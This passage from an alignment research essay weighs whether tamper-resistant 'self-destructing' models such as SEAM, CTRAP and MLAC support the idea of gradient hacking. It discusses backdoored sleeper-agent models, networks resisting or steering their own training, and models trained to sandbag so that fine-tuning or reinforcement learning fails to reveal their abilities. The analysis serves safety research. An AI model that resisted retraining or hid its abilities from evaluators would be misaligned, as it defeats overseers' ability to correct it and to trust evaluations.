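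The experimental results are mixed. When Wang and colleagues diluted the harmful data with ordinary data, the protected Llama 2 kept its full capability and a low harmfulness score. That looks like a fail-hard network keeping its original goals. But if the ordinary data had been restoring the refusals, harmfulness should have been lower than after the same attack with purely harmful data, and with the 20% mixture it was about three times as high. All the scores are low, so this difference may not mean much.

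Kuo and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with a push back toward refusal. Training on their mostly harmless data made a protected Llama 3.1 almost as harmful as an undefended one. So measuring ordinary performance may well prevent a collapse, but it doesn't reliably protect the refusals.

*CTRAP* also compares purely harmful data with a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. On the mixture, the harmful loss fell more slowly, and the curve used as the sign of collapse rose more slowly. *CTRAP* takes this as confirmation that harmful updates activate the trap. The slower changes could also have occurred because the ordinary examples counteracted the damage, or just because each batch contained fewer harmful examples. The doubt about what the curve measures further weakens the comparison.

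If ordinary training can prevent the collapse, it might also weaken the link that causes it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned SEAM models on several ordinary tasks and measured their accuracy, but they didn't then attack those models to see whether they would still collapse. In a hypothetical fail-hard network, the protection would have to survive this sort of training, probably for much longer.

### MLAC resists the loss itself

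MLAC's mechanism is closer to the one Hubinger describes, although it doesn't cause a collapse. Henderson and colleagues explain it using two loss landscapes, one for the desired task and one for the harmful task. The released weights should lie where training can easily reach a good solution for the desired task, but in a poor local optimum or at a saddle point for the harmful task. At a saddle point, the loss surface is flat but slopes down in some directions, so training can stall there. An attacker who follows the gradient of the harmful task's loss should get stuck.

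The obstacle is therefore in the loss that the attacker is minimising, as in the fail-hard argument. Henderson and colleagues accept that an attacker could escape it by resetting part of the network, but this would lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

A fail-hard network starts out fairly good at its trainers' task, and the check makes nearby alternatives look worse. An MLAC model starts out bad at the attacker's task and stays bad, so MLAC tries to steer training without the sudden drop in performance that the fail-hard argument requires. SEAM does produce a drop, but that drop doesn't steer training, which the argument also requires.

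MLAC also had a forerunner in the alignment literature. In *Meta learning to gradient hack*, Pope used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a small network failed to learn a sine function, and he connected this work with gradient hacking. A commenter asked whether the network would never learn the function or would learn it after many thousands of steps.

The same question applies to MLAC, which might put the network in a true local minimum that holds ordinary gradient descent indefinitely, or on a very gentle slope that only delays it. In the later language-model test, the blocked biosecurity knowledge was partly recovered, which suggests that MLAC often provides only delay. Delay might help a deceptive network if training was about to end, but it is weaker protection than Hubinger's ridge.

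### What the built models do support

The best argument for treating self-destructing models as relevant is that they show a kind of coupling is possible. SEAM's collapse on Llama 2 is good evidence that a large network can have weights at which it works normally but loses most of its abilities when someone trains it toward one particular behaviour. Sceptics about gradient hacking could reasonably have doubted this.

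The fail-hard argument also assumes that two networks can behave identically and still respond differently to training. Hubinger relied on this when he told Shah that a network could influence its gradient without editing its own weights. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) support this assumption mathematically in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They show that rewriting a network's weights can change the geometry that gradient descent follows without changing the network's function.

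These constructions are meant to warn developers that removing harmful information from a model doesn't guarantee that the harmful behaviour will be slow to return. In one of them, two standard measures of the remaining information are both zero, yet a single gradient step restores the behaviour. This result makes it harder to dismiss gradient hacking by arguing that a well-behaved network must respond normally to training. But it doesn't show that a network could choose a helpful rewriting for itself.

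In one respect, the attacks on self-destructing models are also too severe a test of the older idea. People who attack an open-weight model may know about the defence and try to get around it, whereas developers training a deceptive network wouldn't know that its check existed. They would probably use standard methods, and wouldn't look for an unusual direction in which to change its goal. A protection that fails against abliteration might therefore still work against these developers. However, they would usually be measuring general performance, so the problem of the check wearing away remains.

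### Why they are not instances of it

In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger sets out a standard for building "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it, much as biologists infect mice with a disease. His team trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Some of the models also learned to reason explicitly about fooling their trainers until deployment.

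The team then gave the models standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023. The bad behaviour survived in the largest models. The deceptive reasoning made it harder to remove in those models but easier in the smallest ones.

Hubinger thinks the important question is whether the model does the bad thing because of its reasoning about training. He considers the models without such reasoning closer to a different threat, in which an outsider plants a hidden behaviour. By this standard, SEAM isn't a model organism of fail-hard protection, because its collapse doesn't depend on reasoning about training, a representation of a goal or a check on whether the goal has changed. A developer planted the collapse, so it is more like the outsider's hidden behaviour, except that a change in the weights triggers it instead of a date in the prompt.

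In his review of *Gradient hacking*, Shimi argues that a network's inner reasoning matters even if the gradients come out the same. A network that is recognisably trying to influence its training is probably misaligned, and may do other dangerous things that a network with the same gradients by accident wouldn't. This is a good reason to keep the narrow definition when judging how dangerous a network is, but it matters less when the question is only whether training can fail to change something.

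Some writers define gradient hacking more broadly. Another reviewer of Hubinger's post argues that it needn't involve a deceptive optimizer. Part of a network might come to fail whenever training favoured its competitors, much as a cancer exploits the body's mechanisms for growth. *Genes did misalignment first* similarly includes circuits that "simply resist being rewritten by gradient descent", and compares them to selfish genes. These circuits wouldn't need a goal, so under this wider definition it wouldn't matter that self-destructing models lack one.

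MLAC might qualify under this wider definition, and so might an anchoring defence if it kept a model's refusals in place. A model that collapses fits less well, because the circuits that produce its refusals don't survive in any useful form. A SEAM model resists rewriting under weak attacks, when it continues to refuse, but not under the strong attacks that make it self-destruct.

SEAM's protection was also put into the weights from outside the network. Its developers had 4,000 examples of the behaviour they wanted to guard against, and an optimizer that could measure both gradients and adjust every weight accordingly. A network in training has no such optimizer to protect its goal, and knowing what gradient descent is would not be enough. The network would have to predict how training might change its goal, then arrange its own computation so that those changes caused a failure.

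The collapse is also too unreliable to protect a network's goal. Independent researchers made models protected by CTRAP and SDD harmful while keeping them largely capable. Developers might still value a defence that stops careless attackers, but a network's goal would have to survive every update in a long training run, and one way around the protection could be enough to change it permanently.

### Can developers' failures tell us about networks?

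The post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* makes the most direct comparison between the two fields, using research on tamper resistance as evidence about gradient hacking. It considers a model that hides a dangerous skill so that its developers will deploy it. Evaluators try to bring out the skill by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on questions paired with correct answers, then test the model on new questions. The model aims to influence the fine-tuning so that its score stays low.

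The post argues that this would be hard for current models. A developer could also build into the network anything it could do through its internal computation and outputs. The developer can also control the data, change the training process and use meta-learning. TAR, the successor to MLAC, has all these advantages, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo it. Either weights that resist fine-tuning don't exist, or TAR can't find them. If a developer with better tools can't find them, a network of roughly human ability probably can't either.

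This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about whether networks have intentions. If developers fail, that is some evidence that networks would fail too, but if they succeed, that shows only that suitable weights exist, because a network would still have to find them with fewer tools. SEAM therefore weakens the suggestion that no such weights exist, at least for the limited purpose of making harmful training destructive, but it does little to show that a network could protect itself.

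The evidence from failure is also limited. The post points out that tamper-resistance methods may improve, and that developers usually apply them after the main training, while a deceptive network might emerge earlier and have longer to act. Casper and colleagues suggest that running these methods for longer, or during pretraining, might make models more resistant. They also observe that existing methods train against only a narrow class of attacks. SEAM's defence took only 500 steps, so developers' best results so far may be well below what is possible.

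The post also defines gradient hacking broadly and says that its case doesn't involve a network preserving its goal. A model that collapsed during fine-tuning would lose its goal, but its skill would be hidden. Evaluators would probably notice that it could no longer write, but they couldn't treat its low score as an upper limit on what it had been able to do. Self-destruction therefore resembles concealing an ability more than protecting a goal.

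One commenter on the post argues that, in theory, resistance should fail. If gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning, in which beliefs change in response to evidence, then suitable counterevidence should be able to reverse any change. Another commenter doubts that real training is so reversible. The failed attempts to repair SEAM fit the second view a little better, although the 10,000 examples used may have been too little counterevidence.

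*Random alignment-related idea* proposes using meta-learning to train a small circuit that resists gradient updates in many different networks, then studying how it works. According to the tamper-resistance post, methods from tamper-resistance research should also help researchers build model organisms. Existing self-destructing models could be useful model organisms because their developers know what they put into them, even though the models lack the goal and the check.

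No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a network installing fail-hard protection in itself. The suggestion that Claude 3 Opus shaped its own training concerns a different mechanism and remains speculative. In the closest experiments, reported in *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back deliberately on selected tasks. Later reinforcement learning failed to bring out the suppressed abilities because the models rarely produced the good answers it would have rewarded.

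Jang and colleagues distinguish this from gradient hacking because the models influence the data they learn from, not the loss landscape. They also found that some current frontier models, when they have enough information about their training, reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration. But the models that resisted training did so because researchers had taught them to, and supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the suppressed abilities.
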